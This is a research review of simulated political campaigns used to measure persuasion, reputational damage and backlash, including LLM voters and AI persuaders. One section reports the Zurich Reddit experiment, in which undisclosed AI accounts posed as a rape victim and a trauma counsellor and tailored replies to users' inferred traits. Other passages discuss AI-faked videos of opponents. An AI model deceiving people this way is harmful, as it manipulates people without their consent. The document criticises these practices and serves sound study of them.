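# Simulated political campaigns as testbeds for AI persuasion, reputational damage and backlash

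## What a simulated campaign is and when to use one

A simulated political campaign is an invented election that researchers run under controlled conditions to see how messages affect opinions and votes. Both the voters and the campaigners may be people or AI systems. *ElecTwit* (Bao, 2026) is a small example in which large language models (LLMs), the AI systems that produce text, play every role. Two candidates compete for 16 voters on an imitation of X (formerly Twitter), where all of them read the same feed and reply to one another. Another AI agent, the "eventor", writes news items that may be true or false, and on days 4 and 8 it produces a scandal about whichever candidate is ahead. After the last day, every voter must choose a candidate.

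Like Bao's simulation, every design has voters, campaigners, a channel, events and an outcome measure. Each of Bao's voters has a profile of scores from −100 to 100 on six political topics and five personality traits. The campaigners have the same kind of profile, and Bao made the two candidates' profiles nearly opposite so that they would have something to disagree about. The channel is the feed, with a limit of 280 characters per message and nine hourly rounds a day. The channel matters because it determines exposure, meaning whether a voter sees a message that was posted. Voters on a single shared feed see nearly everything posted, but on a network where they follow different accounts, a campaign can post many messages that hardly anyone reads.

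ElecTwit measures outcomes by vote, with a poll at the end of each day, but the winner is a coarse measure. In six runs with the same voter profiles, candidates played by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash won all four contests they entered. When Bao changed the profiles from run to run, Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini came out level. Bao concedes that the first result may be chance. Trust ratings or opinion scores for each voter would have provided far more data from the same runs.

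### Who persuades and who is persuaded

The kind of campaign to build depends on whose behaviour is being studied. If it is voters' behaviour, real people should play the voters. *Dynamic Process Tracing Methodology* describes a web platform on which campaign headlines scroll down the participant's screen. Participants can click on a headline to read the item, but the other headlines keep scrolling, so they miss some information while they read, much as they would in a real campaign. The messages can also come from an AI system. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), participants read a consent form that mentioned conversation with an AI model, rated their attitude to a political issue on a 0–100 scale, talked with the model or read a message it had written, and then rated their attitude again before a debriefing. The study had no candidates, but the same procedure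 would work just as well with two invented ones.

Designs of this kind can establish whether a message changes what people think, and by how much, because researchers can randomly assign who sees it. They are much weaker at measuring effects that depend on people or campaigns responding to each other. A participant alone with a screen does not pass a rumour on to friends, and rival campaigns do not get three weeks to answer each other. Each repetition also requires paying new participants.

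A second arrangement has human players and artificial voters. In *On Capturing the Narrative* (Vassar, Masood and Pearce, 2026), for example, student teams built bots to sway 4,000 simulated citizens. The unknown is what people will try when they have the tools to manipulate voters and a score to chase. The design cannot establish that the winning tactic would work on a human electorate, because the designers wrote the rules for how the citizens change their minds. A winning team has found out what those rules reward.

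In a simulated campaign, AI systems play both the campaigners and the voters, so researchers can replay the same election hundreds of times and change one thing. Nasim and Fay (2026), in *Competing Influence in LLM Populations*, ran 992 simulations of a society of 30 artificial voters, in which one campaign argued for a claim and another argued against it. Researchers can use this many runs to test, for instance, whether a campaign does better by spending its budget early or late against an opponent who spends early. No experiment with human voters could test this by rerunning the same election. However, the simulations can't show how large the effect would be in people, and Nasim and Fay say their findings describe artificial populations, not human opinion.

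### Simulators that forecast elections

Some election simulators look much like these but serve a different purpose. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *ElectionSim*, collected 171 million tweets from 2020, reduced them to a pool of about a million users, and used trained classifiers to guess each user's sex, age, race, ideology and party. They then drew samples from the pool to match each state's electorate and had LLMs answer poll questions as those users. The simulation picked the right winner of the 2020 US presidential election in 47 of 51 contests (the fifty states and the District of Columbia). Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *FlockVote*, created 1,000 artificial voters for each of seven swing states, gave them a summary of the candidates' positions on the economy, immigration and abortion, and asked each for the probability of voting for Donald Trump, for Kamala Harris, or for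 neither. The simulation matched the 2024 result in every state but Nevada, where it had Harris ahead by 0.17 points. *Diagnosing Korean-Language LLM Political Bias via Census-Grounded Agent Simulation* (2026) names Dynamo, from the company Aaru, as an early commercial example, and adds that all earlier simulators based on census data were built for the United States.

Neither ElectionSim nor FlockVote includes rival campaigners. The simulated voters receive a description of themselves, along with a briefing in FlockVote, and then answer. The simulation succeeds if the total matches a known result, but it can match even if no individual voter would react to an attack advertisement as a person does. It can also match because the model learned the result in training. Zhou and colleagues chose the 2024 election as their main test for this reason, and the concern applies directly to ElectionSim's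 47 states, since the 2020 result was public long before anyone trained the models.

The boundary, though, depends more on how a simulation is used than on how it is built. Zhou and colleagues call FlockVote a "computational laboratory". Adding an attack to the briefing and rerunning the same thousand voters would make it a crude testbed, meaning a reusable setting in which one element changes while the rest stays fixed. The match with the 2024 result would still not be evidence that the simulated voters responded realistically to the attack.

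### Persuasion, reputational damage and backlash

Persuasion is a change in someone's opinion or vote caused by a message or conversation. Reputational damage is a loss of trust in, or support for, the person the message is about. Backlash is a loss of trust in, or support for, the sender because of the message or the method.

One message can do all of this at once. Suppose Adler and Brandt are running for mayor of an invented town, and Adler's campaign posts: "Brandt voted to close the Eastside clinic, then took a donation from the firm that bought the site." Researchers show this post to a random half of the voters. The other half see a neutral post from Adler's campaign about the date of the election. Afterwards everyone answers the same questions, with these (made-up) results:

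| | Neutral post | Attack post | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would vote for Brandt | 45% | 39% | −6 points |
| Would vote for Adler | 40% | 42% | +2 points |
| Undecided | 15% | 19% | +4 points |
| Trust in Brandt (0–10) | 6.0 | 4.8 | −1.2 |
| Trust in Adler (0–10) | 5.5 | 5.0 | −0.5 |

The changes in voting intention are persuasion, the fall in trust in Brandt is reputational damage, and the fall in trust in Adler is backlash. A researcher who recorded only the vote would call the attack a success because Adler went from five points behind to three ahead. They would miss that trust in Adler also fell and that most of the voters who left Brandt did not go to Adler. Reputational damage is strictly a form of persuasion about a person, but it needs its own question because a voter can stop trusting Brandt and still vote for Brandt.

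Backlash may arise because voters resent what Adler's campaign said or how it reached them. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) tests the second by asking participants to imagine that a campaign they disagree with has contacted them. In one version, a human campaigner shares information and answers questions. In the other, an AI chatbot does the same, and the wording is almost identical, so any difference in how people judge the two comes from the method of contact. A testbed also has to record what voters know about the sender, because an anonymous smear can damage Brandt without giving voters anyone to punish, at least until someone traces it to Adler.

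### Why not study real campaigns

Observing real campaigns has become harder. X withdrew free access for academic researchers in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, the year after (Boutopoulou 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). A British taskforce's report, with Boutopoulou as lead author, concluded in September 2026 that researchers still face significant barriers (Gardener 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*). *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues 2026) gives restricted and fragmented data as a reason for simulating influence campaigns. Even with better access to platform records, researchers would see who posted and who liked a post, but seldom whose vote changed.

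Researchers can also try to persuade people on a platform without telling them. A University of Zurich team did this between November 2024 and March 2025 on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Users award a "delta" to commenters who shift their view, so the forum has a built-in outcome measure.

In the procedure described by Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) in *How Far Did They Go?*, LLMs wrote sixteen candidate replies to each post, an LLM judge picked one by tournament, and an undisclosed AI account posted it after a random delay. Some replies were generic. Others drew on the user's sex, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which a separate model had guessed from the user's posting history. A third set came from a model with extra training on comments that had earned deltas, which users award to replies that change their view. The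 accounts also posed as people, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to *META*, the forum moderators' public notice (CMV Mod Team, 2025). The Decoder reported 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, or about one delta for every thirteen comments.

Protest stopped publication of the results, but the experiment was already over. Accounts often say that protest halted it, and Jaidka and Ahmed use that word in their abstract, but in their own chronology the researchers wrote to the moderators on 17 March 2025, after the trial had ended, and the moderators told the forum on 26 April. None of the people in the trial had agreed to take part, the forum banned undisclosed AI comments, and the CMV Mod Team wrote that they would have refused if asked. They also objected that the researchers had moved from the "values based arguments" authorised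 by the ethics commission to personalised ones without going back to the commission. The university at first held that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. After Reddit announced legal demands, the university told 404 Media, for *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, that the researchers had decided not to publish.

No binding rule had prevented the trial. The ethics committee had advised the team to inform participants as far as possible and to obey the platform's rules, but its advice had no legal force. The committee has since promised stricter review and consultation with online communities before such studies, and a similar proposal now seems unlikely to be approved. Sara Gilbert, a research director at Cornell University, raised an objection that goes beyond individual consent. In comments included in Retraction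 Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), she argued that the trial had harmed the forum itself, because its members can no longer assume that they are arguing with a person.

Little of scientific value survives from the Reddit experiment. Reddit allowed the moderators to release an archive of the AI comments, and Jaidka and Ahmed had an LLM label the 1,532 comments from 33 accounts in it. About 67% referred to the other user's identity or claimed an identity for the writer, 75% appealed to outside sources, and 65% appealed to personal experience. The archive is a useful record of what covert persuaders wrote, but it does not show which model or condition produced each comment, so nobody can use it to tell whether the personalised replies were more persuasive than the generic ones. Forum members also questioned whether the researchers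 could know that all the users the AI replied to were human. In a simulated campaign, researchers can log the condition and recipient of every message, and the voters are either artificial or people who have consented.

### The no-campaign baseline

A real election happens only once. If a candidate gains support during a campaign, even a field study with full consent and perfect records cannot observe how the same electorate would have behaved without the campaign.

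A simulation can supply that copy. Suppose 40% of the voters support Adler at the start of a run and 46% at the end, a rise of 6 points. The researchers run the election again with the same voters, the same starting opinions and the same news, but with the campaigners absent, and support rises from 40% to 44%. This second run is the no-campaign baseline, and the 4 points are baseline drift: the opinion change that happens anyway. The campaign's effect is the difference between the two changes:

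(46 − 40) − (44 − 40) = 6 − 4 = 2 points.

Without the baseline, the researchers would have estimated the campaign's effect at three times its actual size. They could also have mistaken a harmful campaign for a helpful one. If Adler's support had risen by 8 points in the baseline, the same 6-point gain would mean that campaigning had lowered it by 2 points.

Artificial voters' opinions can drift even without a campaign, because the voters talk to one another and react to the news, and the LLM behind them may lean towards one answer. Nasim and Fay therefore matched each campaign run with a no-campaign run that used the same network, personas and starting attitudes. When two campaigns argued over the false claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, drift made up about two fifths of the raw change in average opinion. LLM voters behave differently from run to run, so a gap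 of 2 points between a single pair of runs could easily be noise. Nasim and Fay repeated their main conditions 16 to 20 times.

The baseline has to differ from the campaign run only in the campaigners. An eventor like Bao's, which aims its scandal at whoever is leading, could hit Brandt in one run and Adler in the other. The difference between the runs would then combine the effects of the campaign and the scandal. Fixing the scandal's target and text beforehand avoids this. Comparing the two runs measures the effect of the whole campaign. To measure the effect of the clinic attack alone, researchers need another run in which both campaigns carry on as before and only that post is missing.

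## Measuring damage to a candidate with human voters

In the Adler and Brandt example, each voter read one post and answered a few questions. This kind of survey experiment is cheap and can estimate the effect of one attack quite precisely, but every participant sees the attack, usually on a candidate they first heard of a minute earlier. In a real campaign, many voters already like or dislike Brandt when the clinic story comes out, some never read it, and the rest read it among many other things. The political scientists Richard Lau and David Redlawsk built a mock campaign, the Dynamic Process Tracing Environment, to reproduce those conditions in the laboratory.

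### A campaign that scrolls past

Earlier experiments on how people choose often used an "information board", a fixed grid on which participants can look up any fact about any option at any time. This makes comparing candidates much easier than it is in an election. Lau and Redlawsk replaced the grid with the scrolling headlines described earlier. Only a few are on the screen at once, and participants can read two or three before the positions change, according to *Dynamic Process Tracing Methodology*. Each headline gives a candidate's name and a topic but doesn't show whether the news is good or bad, so participants cannot selectively skip bad news about their favourite.

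The software records which items each person opens and for how long. It interrupts the campaign several times for a "poll", in which participants rate every candidate and name the one they would vote for, and at the end they vote. The researcher can see how a participant rated Brandt before the attack, whether they opened it, and whether any damage lasted until the vote. A single-message survey can also include a rating beforehand, but it can't show whether people would have chosen to read the attack, or whether the tenth piece of bad news does more harm than the first.

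Anyone who wants to use the method today will have to rebuild the software, because it needed Adobe Flash, which Adobe has withdrawn. On his university web page, *Professor David P. Redlawsk*, Redlawsk calls the system "essentially non-operational" and says he has not yet found money for a rewrite.

### How much bad news a favourite can survive

When people hear bad news about a candidate they already like, they often defend the candidate. They doubt the news or recall everything good they know about the candidate, and may end up liking the candidate more. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, and Redlawsk (2002) reported evidence of it from an earlier experiment with moving information. If motivated reasoning had no limit, bad news could never damage a candidate among supporters. Redlawsk, Civettini and Emmerson (2010) looked for that limit in *The Affective Tipping Point*.

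The researchers recruited 207 non-students in eastern Iowa and paid each $20. Participants registered as Democrats or Republicans, then had 25 minutes to learn about four invented candidates in their own party's presidential primary. The material covered 27 issues as well as endorsements, personality and background. After about seven minutes, participants rated each candidate from 0 to 100. From then on, the software changed the information they would find about the candidate they liked best.

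It did so by giving the favourite positions that the participant disliked. Participants had filled in a questionnaire about their own views at the start, and the researchers had written eight possible positions for each issue. A participant in favour of abortion rights might click on the favourite's abortion policy and find that the candidate opposed them. The researchers randomly set the share of available information that would be unwelcome at 0, 10, 20, 40 or 80%. Participants rated the candidates again at about 13 and 20 minutes, and once more after the vote.

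Redlawsk and colleagues dropped 18 people who had not finished, had not taken the task seriously, or had opened far too few or too many items. The remaining 189 did not get exactly the dose the researchers had assigned, because they chose what to open and because someone with a mixture of liberal and conservative views will sometimes disagree with almost any candidate.

| Assigned share of unwelcome information | Participants | Average share they met | Rating of the favourite by the end |
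|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37 | 15.5% | Rose slightly |
| 10% | 37 | 24.2% | Rose slightly |
| 20% | 34 | 34.3% | No significant change |
| 40% | 43 | 39.3% | Fell |
| 80% | 38 | 74.6% | Fell |

To locate the turning point, the researchers needed the effect of the share people met, but that share depended partly on the participants themselves. They therefore used the assigned share, which was random, to predict the share met, and fitted a curve to the predictions (an instrumental-variable regression). With *x* as the percentage of unwelcome information, the part of the change in rating that depends on *x* is:

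1.207*x* − 0.055*x*² + 0.0005*x*³

The curve peaks where its slope, 1.207 − 0.110*x* + 0.0015*x*², is zero, at *x* ≈ 13.4. Up to about 13%, more bad news went with a higher rating. At the peak, the favourite is rated about 7.5 points above a candidate with whom the participant agrees on everything. The favourite's rating falls below that candidate's only at about 28%.

Other measurements fit the idea that participants were defending their favourite. They spent about 0.6 seconds longer on unwelcome items than on welcome ones, after adjustment for item length and reading speed. Those who saw a little bad news later remembered more good things about the candidate than those who saw none. Redlawsk and colleagues think that anxiety eventually stops people defending their favourite, because worried voters pay closer attention. Negative feelings rose with the share of bad news, then eased in the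 group that saw the most, where fewer than 20% still voted for their original favourite. This evidence is only correlational. The researchers also tried to make half the participants anxious by telling them that the project's funding depended on their performance, but this had too little effect to test the explanation.

### What the turning point can bear

The experiment gives good evidence that a little bad news did no measurable damage and that a lot of it did. The evidence that a little bad news *helps* is much weaker. The curve's slope at zero, which is its first coefficient, is 1.207 (standard error 0.712, p = 0.092), so the data are quite compatible with a flat start. The researchers also found no statistically significant difference between the rating changes in the 0, 10 and 20% groups.

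I would put even less weight on the figure of 13%.

It lies below the 15.5% share of bad news that even the 0% group saw on average, so its position depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve. The 20% and 40% groups saw nearly the same share of bad news (34% and 39%), yet only the 40% group lowered its rating of its favourite candidate.

Groups of about 37 are too small for this question. Suppose individual changes in rating have a standard deviation of 20 points, which is a guess but not an extreme one. Comparing two groups of 37 would then have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 13 points. To detect a difference of 4 points with the same chance, a researcher would need about 390 people in each group.

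Participants' attachments to candidates were also shallow. By the first poll, the average participant had opened 15 to 20 items spread over four candidates, so they had read only four or five about their "favourite". Redlawsk and colleagues chose a primary to exclude party loyalty, and they expect strong partisans in a general election to stick with their candidate much longer despite bad news. The bad news in the study was mostly disagreement over policy, and a scandal might work differently. The headlines also had no named source, so participants had no attacker to blame.

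Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the turning point. The 2002 experiment supports the claim that liking can rise after bad news, but it came earlier and from the same research programme. Neither 13% nor 28% is well enough established to use as a threshold when programming artificial voters.

### An election with money at stake

In the Iowa experiment, a rating could be called wrong only because it moved in the wrong direction. *Campaign messages, polling, and elections* (Giovannoni and Feltovich, 2022) reports a laboratory election in which candidates differ in actual quality and voters lose money by choosing badly. Participants play both the politicians and the citizens. The incumbent's quality determines how much the economy produces. The incumbent decides how much of that output to give to the citizens, keeps the rest, and then faces a challenger.

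In Giovannoni and Feltovich's experiment, politicians know their own quality, but citizens have to infer it from an imperfect record. For example, suppose one incumbent has 100 units and another has 50, and each hands out 40. They look the same to citizens, although the first is capable but greedy and the second is generous but has little to give. The experiment varied how widely candidates' quality differed and whether they could send messages. When messages were allowed, both candidates could send citizens up to 140 characters in their own words after a straw poll and before the final vote.

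Challengers attacked more when the incumbent had performed poorly and when quality varied widely. Incumbents praised themselves less in those conditions. Citizens did better when candidates could campaign, because they became better at picking good politicians and holding them to account.

If Brandt really did sell out the clinic, a fall in trust in Brandt leaves voters better informed, and a testbed that counts every such fall as harm will treat a true accusation like a smear. Giovannoni and Feltovich could tell true accusations from smears because they knew each politician's actual quality. A designer can do the same by fixing the facts about Brandt in advance and checking whether an attack moves voters' beliefs towards or away from those facts. The welfare result may not carry over to lying campaigns with far more reach than a 140-character note.

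Researchers have to classify free-text messages before they can count attacks. In the original experiment, three people coded each message and the majority decided. Whether a message is negative seems easy to judge. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, labelled 100 of the messages independently, without training or discussion, and any two of them agreed 98.7% of the time. On emotive rhetoric in parliamentary speeches, the same three agreed only 53% of the time, no better than chance. Across 14 such tasks, recent LLMs agreed with the human coders about as often as the coders agreed with each other, so an LLM can probably count negative messages in a larger mock election. Using one to count "emotional" attacks would be riskier without a much more careful definition.

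### Voting on inkblots

Szymanski, Cross and colleagues (2025) used inkblots instead of candidates in *An experimental study of the influence of anonymous information on social media*. They showed 300 Americans ten Rorschach inkblots and asked them to choose the best of four descriptions of each, rate their confidence and write a comment explaining the choice. Hardly anyone has a political stake in an inkblot, so existing loyalties could not affect their answers. About two weeks later, the researchers began inviting participants to judge the same inkblots again, and 242 returned.

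One group simply repeated the task, which shows how often people change their minds with no new influence. A second group saw their own earlier comments. A third saw five anonymous comments favouring the most popular description from the first round, and a fourth saw five favouring the runner-up.

Compared with simple repetition, comments supporting the leading description multiplied the odds of choosing it by 2.37, and comments supporting the runner-up multiplied its odds by 4.34. An odds ratio of 4.34 would raise the share of people choosing a description from 25% to about 59%. In the fourth group, the top two descriptions swapped places on seven of the ten inkblots. Participants who had been confident at first were less likely to give way.

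Szymanski and colleagues describe the design as an abstraction of an election, but they go too far in concluding that such comments could change who wins one. A person gives up nothing by changing their mind about an inkblot, and the study's finding on confidence suggests that committed voters would be swayed less. The researchers also picked the comments by hand for quality and told participants that the description was "one of the popular choices", so the effect combines good arguments with a hint about what other people think. Every outside comment was anonymous, so the experiment can't show whether a named author would have had more or less influence.

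The inkblots are most useful to a testbed as an easy way to try out the procedure. They can show whether planted comments affect participants at all and how much choices vary without them. But they measure persuasion towards an option and involve no one whose reputation could be damaged.

### Choosing candidates, messages and votes

Invented candidates give the researcher control. Nobody has heard of Brandt, so the researcher can assign Brandt's record at random, and a false accusation defames no real person. But voters have little attachment to an invented candidate, which probably exaggerates the damage an attack can do. In the Niskanen Center conversation *When information about candidates persuades voters*, the political scientist Joshua Kalla says that persuasion effects are larger in nonpartisan races than in partisan ones, and larger early in a campaign than near election day. A mock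 contest between unknown candidates without party labels resembles the conditions in which voters are easiest to persuade. Giving invented candidates real party labels would restore some of the voters' resistance to persuasion while keeping most of the researcher's control.

Experiments with AI persuaders have mostly used real issues or real politicians. Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*, for example, reports on chatbots that argued for actual candidates in the United States, Canada and Poland. Few experiments, if any, seem to have shown human voters AI-written attacks on invented candidates over a whole mock campaign. The scrolling design would suit such experiments well. An LLM could write the item behind each headline in several tones from the same facts, and the click record would show who read which version. A chatbot would fit less easily, since a ten-minute conversation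 would take two fifths of a 25-minute campaign.

One message and a large sample are enough to measure the effect of the clinic post on people who read it. Studying repetition, timing or rebuttal requires a stream of messages. Redlawsk and Mattes, in *Negative Campaigning*, used a stream to study what voters do when candidates' positive and negative claims contradict each other and somebody may be lying.

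With a stream, some participants will never open the attack. Comparing openers with non-openers is misleading because they are different kinds of people, so researchers have to compare everyone who was offered the attack with everyone who was not. Suppose that trust in Brandt is 0.6 points lower among those offered the attack, and that 60% of them opened it. If the offer had no effect on those who didn't open it, the average effect on those who did is 0.6 ÷ 0.6 = 1 point. This calculation works only with a neutral headline, such as "Brandt and the Eastside clinic", because a headline that contains the accusation reaches people who never click.

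The last choice is whether participants' earnings depend on how they vote. The Iowa participants received the same $20 whomever they chose, so they could stay loyal to a favourite without losing money, as real voters can. In Giovannoni and Feltovich's election, a bad choice reduced a citizen's own earnings, which rewards careful judgement but makes voting more like an investment than it usually is. Votes that affect earnings are better for measuring whether campaign messages help people identify a good candidate, while ratings that don't are better for measuring how far supporters will excuse a bad one. Neither measures behaviour in a real election. *Negative campaigning, fundraising, and voter turnout* criticises much of the earlier work for the same reason and reports a field experiment with candidates who were actually running for office, in which negative messages changed what voters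 did and sometimes worked better than positive ones.

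## Measuring the cost to the campaign that attacks or uses AI

An attack can lower trust in Brandt and still be a mistake if Adler loses more from it than Brandt does. Suppose Adler's campaign had an AI system write the clinic post, and part of the accusation was false. Voters could then blame Adler for attacking an opponent, for lying, or for using AI to write the post. Comparing people who saw the post with people who didn't would measure only the combined effect of these three reasons. To find out what voters are punishing, a researcher needs a separate comparison for each.

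| Cost to Adler | Versions to compare | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking | A true attack on Brandt, or a neutral post | Sender, topic and length, with no mention of AI |
| Being caught deceiving | A false attack that voters later learn Adler made up, or the same attack with no correction | The attack |
| Using AI honestly | A true post presented as written by AI, or by Adler's staff | Every word of the post |

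In the deception comparison, the correction also repairs Brandt's reputation, so the simulation has to measure trust in Adler as well as the vote. To test whether AI makes a lie worse, it needs another version in which voters learn that Adler's staff made up the accusation without AI.

### What attacks cost on average

In *The Effects of Negative Political Campaigns*, Lau, Sigelman and Rovner (2007) pooled 294 findings from 111 published and unpublished studies. Each finding compared negative campaigning with something positive, neutral or at least less negative. They put the findings on one scale using *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. If trust scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, for example, a *d* of 0.2 is a difference of 0.4 points. Where a study reported only a regression, they usually converted its *t* statistic with the formula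 *d* = 2*t*/√*df*, where *df* is the degrees of freedom. They gave larger studies more weight.

People remembered negative campaigns somewhat better than positive ones (*d* of about 0.28), although the difference was statistically significant only under some of the adjustments. They also learned slightly more from negative campaigns, by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The pooled evidence did not show that attacks are an effective way to win votes or that they reduce turnout, though they slightly lowered trust in government. Lau and colleagues had reached much the same conclusions in 1999 with fewer than half as many studies. According to the Polarization Research Lab's *What the research shows*, later work has generally agreed with these conclusions, and where attacks reduce liking for the target, they reduce liking for the attacker more.

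An average like this can hide attacks that work. Lau and colleagues point out that if attacking helped challengers and hurt incumbents, pooling the two would make attacks appear to have no effect. In studies of real campaigns, attacking can also look worse than it is because candidates who are behind are more likely both to attack and to lose. Random assignment removes that problem. The field experiment in which negative messages sometimes beat positive ones is a good reason not to build a fixed penalty for attacking into a simulation.

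### A third candidate who stays out

Most of the examples so far have two candidates. Suppose a third, Costa, joins the race between Adler and Brandt and attacks nobody. Adler's attack lowers Brandt's support by 4 points and Adler's own by 3, and all the voters they lose go to Costa. The last column shows what would happen if a second attack had the same effect.

| | Before | After one attack | After two attacks |
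|---|---|---|---|
| Adler | 40 | 37 | 34 |
| Brandt | 38 | 34 | 30 |
| Costa | 22 | 29 | 36 |

Adler's lead over Brandt grows from 2 points to 3 after the first attack, so a campaign that tracked only that gap would think the attack had worked. But Costa benefits most, gaining 7 points without doing anything. After the second attack, Adler leads Brandt by 4 points but has lost the election to Costa.

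In a two-way race, the same attack helps Adler. If the 4 points Brandt loses go to Adler and the 3 points Adler loses go to Brandt, Adler's lead grows by 2 points. If those voters all stay home, it grows by 1 point. Adler gains on Brandt whenever the attack drives away more of Brandt's voters than Adler's own.

Galasso, Nannicini and Nunnari (2023), in *Positive Spillovers from Negative Campaigning*, give a simple model of why this happens. Each voter has a personal liking, *s*, for one candidate, and all voters share an opinion of how good each candidate is. Suppose those shared opinions start out equal, and Adler's attack lowers the opinion of Brandt by *b* and of Adler by *a*. With Costa in the race, Brandt's supporters switch to Costa, whose standing hasn't changed, if their *s* is less than *b*, and Adler's do the same if theirs is less than *a*. With only two candidates, voters compare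 the two falls, so if *b* is larger than *a*, Brandt loses the supporters whose *s* is less than *b* − *a* and Adler loses nobody.

Galasso and colleagues tested the idea in an invented election with 2,971 Italian participants. They imagined that they had just moved to a small town where the mayor, Baldi, was standing for re-election against one challenger, Landi, or, in a three-way version, against Landi and Vanni. Participants watched a short video of each candidate, played by an actor. Baldi and Vanni always talked about their own programmes. Landi presented his programme, calmly blamed Baldi for the town's problems, or made the same accusations while shouting and banging the table. The candidates had no party labels, and participants had to choose one of them.

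| Landi's video | Two-way race: Landi | Two-way race: Baldi | Three-way race: Landi | Three-way race: Baldi | Three-way race: Vanni |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own programme | 54% | 46% | 29.4% | 34.7% | 35.9% |
| Calm attack | 46% | 54% | 17.0% | 30.0% | 53.0% |
| Aggressive attack | 32.5% | 67.5% | 14.9% | 30.7% | 54.4% |

Attacking hurt Landi in both races. In the three-way race, Vanni gained 17 points from the calm attack although he was not involved in it, while Baldi's small loss was not statistically significant. Participants also had less confidence in Landi, with 34% expecting him to run a successful government after the positive video but only 19% after the calm attack. Shouting hurt him much more than attacking calmly when there were two candidates, but only slightly more when there were three, perhaps because most voters who disliked attacks had already switched to Vanni.

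Weak loyalties probably exaggerate these effects, as in other contests between invented candidates. The comparison also makes attacking look worse than it is, because Landi's alternative was a video about his own plans, and part of the 12-point drop may be support that video would have won him. Adler's comparison avoids this problem by using a neutral post about the election date.

The same researchers also ran a field experiment in the 2015 race for mayor of Cava de' Tirreni, a town of about 55,000 people in southern Italy. One of the challengers, Armando Lamberti, let them decide what his volunteers would say on the doorstep. In 18 randomly chosen precincts the volunteers promoted Lamberti, in another 18 they criticised the incumbent, and in the other 19 they didn't campaign door to door. Lamberti did not know which precincts got which message. The researchers measured the effects using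 the official vote.

The other main challenger did 3.7 points better where Lamberti's volunteers attacked than where they were positive (standard error 1.8), or 2.7 points better after adjusting for the previous election (standard error 1.1). Lamberti and the incumbent did an estimated 0.8 and 0.4 points worse, but neither difference was distinguishable from zero. The other challenger did better than in uncanvassed precincts only where Lamberti's volunteers had attacked, which helps to explain his gain.

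This is decent evidence that a bystander can gain in a real election, but it fits the model less well than it first appears. The attacker and the target together lost only 1.2 of the 3.7 points, so the other 2.5 must have come from minor candidates, whom the attack didn't mention. With 36 precincts, that may be noise. Galasso and colleagues also concede that voters who turned against the incumbent may have picked the challenger with the better chance of winning, since Lamberti finished a distant third. The attack was also mild. In a post-election survey of 857 voters, 35% of those in the attack precincts thought Lamberti's campaign had been negative, against 23% in the positive ones.

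A testbed should include either a third candidate or the option of not voting. Otherwise, voters who now dislike both Adler and Brandt still have to support one of them, and the researcher can't see that they would have preferred neither.

### When voters learn that a party used AI to deceive

Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, asked whether a party loses support when people hear that it has used AI to deceive. They began with a survey of 1,199 Americans, who disapproved of AI in campaigns quite broadly. Even when the AI was used to allocate a campaign's resources, people agreed in 48% of responses that this was not how campaigns should act, and this rose to 70% for fake social media posts from invented supporters.

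To test whether this hurts parties' ratings, the researchers recruited about 1,500 each of Democrats, Republicans and independents. Some read that Democratic candidates were using AI to make videos of opponents saying and doing things that never happened. Others read the same about Republican candidates, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated both parties and how far they agreed that using AI was "not how political campaigns should act", all on seven-point scales. The table shows differences from the control group, with 95% confidence intervals for the party ratings.

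| Participants | Party accused | Belief that AI use breaks campaign norms | Rating of the accused party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | Democrats | +0.56 | −0.12 (−0.28 to 0.05) |
| Democrats | Republicans | +0.84 | −0.08 (−0.23 to 0.06) |
| Independents | Democrats | +0.50 | −0.09 (−0.28 to 0.11) |
| Independents | Republicans | +0.62 | +0.11 (−0.09 to 0.31) |
| Republicans | Democrats | +0.54 | −0.02 (−0.19 to 0.15) |
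| Republicans | Republicans | +0.23 | +0.14 (−0.03 to 0.31) |

All six groups disapproved more than the control group, but none of them significantly lowered its rating of the party responsible. Republicans did not punish Democrats for faking videos, probably in part because they already rated Democrats at about 2.5 out of 7. Jungherr and colleagues also tested whether the effects were small enough to dismiss, and could rule out changes larger than about a fifth of a standard deviation, or 0.26 to 0.34 points on this scale.

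A loss smaller than that could still matter in a close race. More importantly, the accusation in the text was against unnamed "candidates from the Democratic Party" or "candidates from the Republican Party". People have had years to form an opinion of a party, so one paragraph about unnamed candidates is unlikely to change it. If voters learned that Adler had faked a video of Brandt, Adler might lose a lot of support without any change in the party's rating, but the experiment doesn't test this.

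It also can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of lying, because the control group read about neither. An earlier experiment by the same researchers, with 1,985 participants, comes closer to separating them. Everyone outside its control group read about one of three uses of AI: making fake videos, doing routine work such as drafting emails, or tailoring messages to individual voters. Those who read about fake videos scored 1.4 to 1.6 points higher on the norm question than those who read about the other uses. Party ratings again did not differ, but this time the text accused every party, so no party looked better than the others.

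Participants who had read about fake videos did become more opposed to AI itself, with 38% supporting an immediate halt to the development and use of powerful AI, compared with 29% of the control group. When a campaign deceives people with AI, much of the reputational damage may therefore fall on others.

### When a campaign uses AI honestly

The choice of comparison can reverse the result for honest AI use. In the experiment with 1,985 people, those who read about emails or tailored messages disapproved of AI in campaigns less than the control group did, by 0.8 and 1.0 points respectively. The control group read nothing and may well have been thinking of deepfakes. A researcher who relied on this comparison would conclude that honest AI use improves a campaign's image. The useful comparison is with a person doing the same job.

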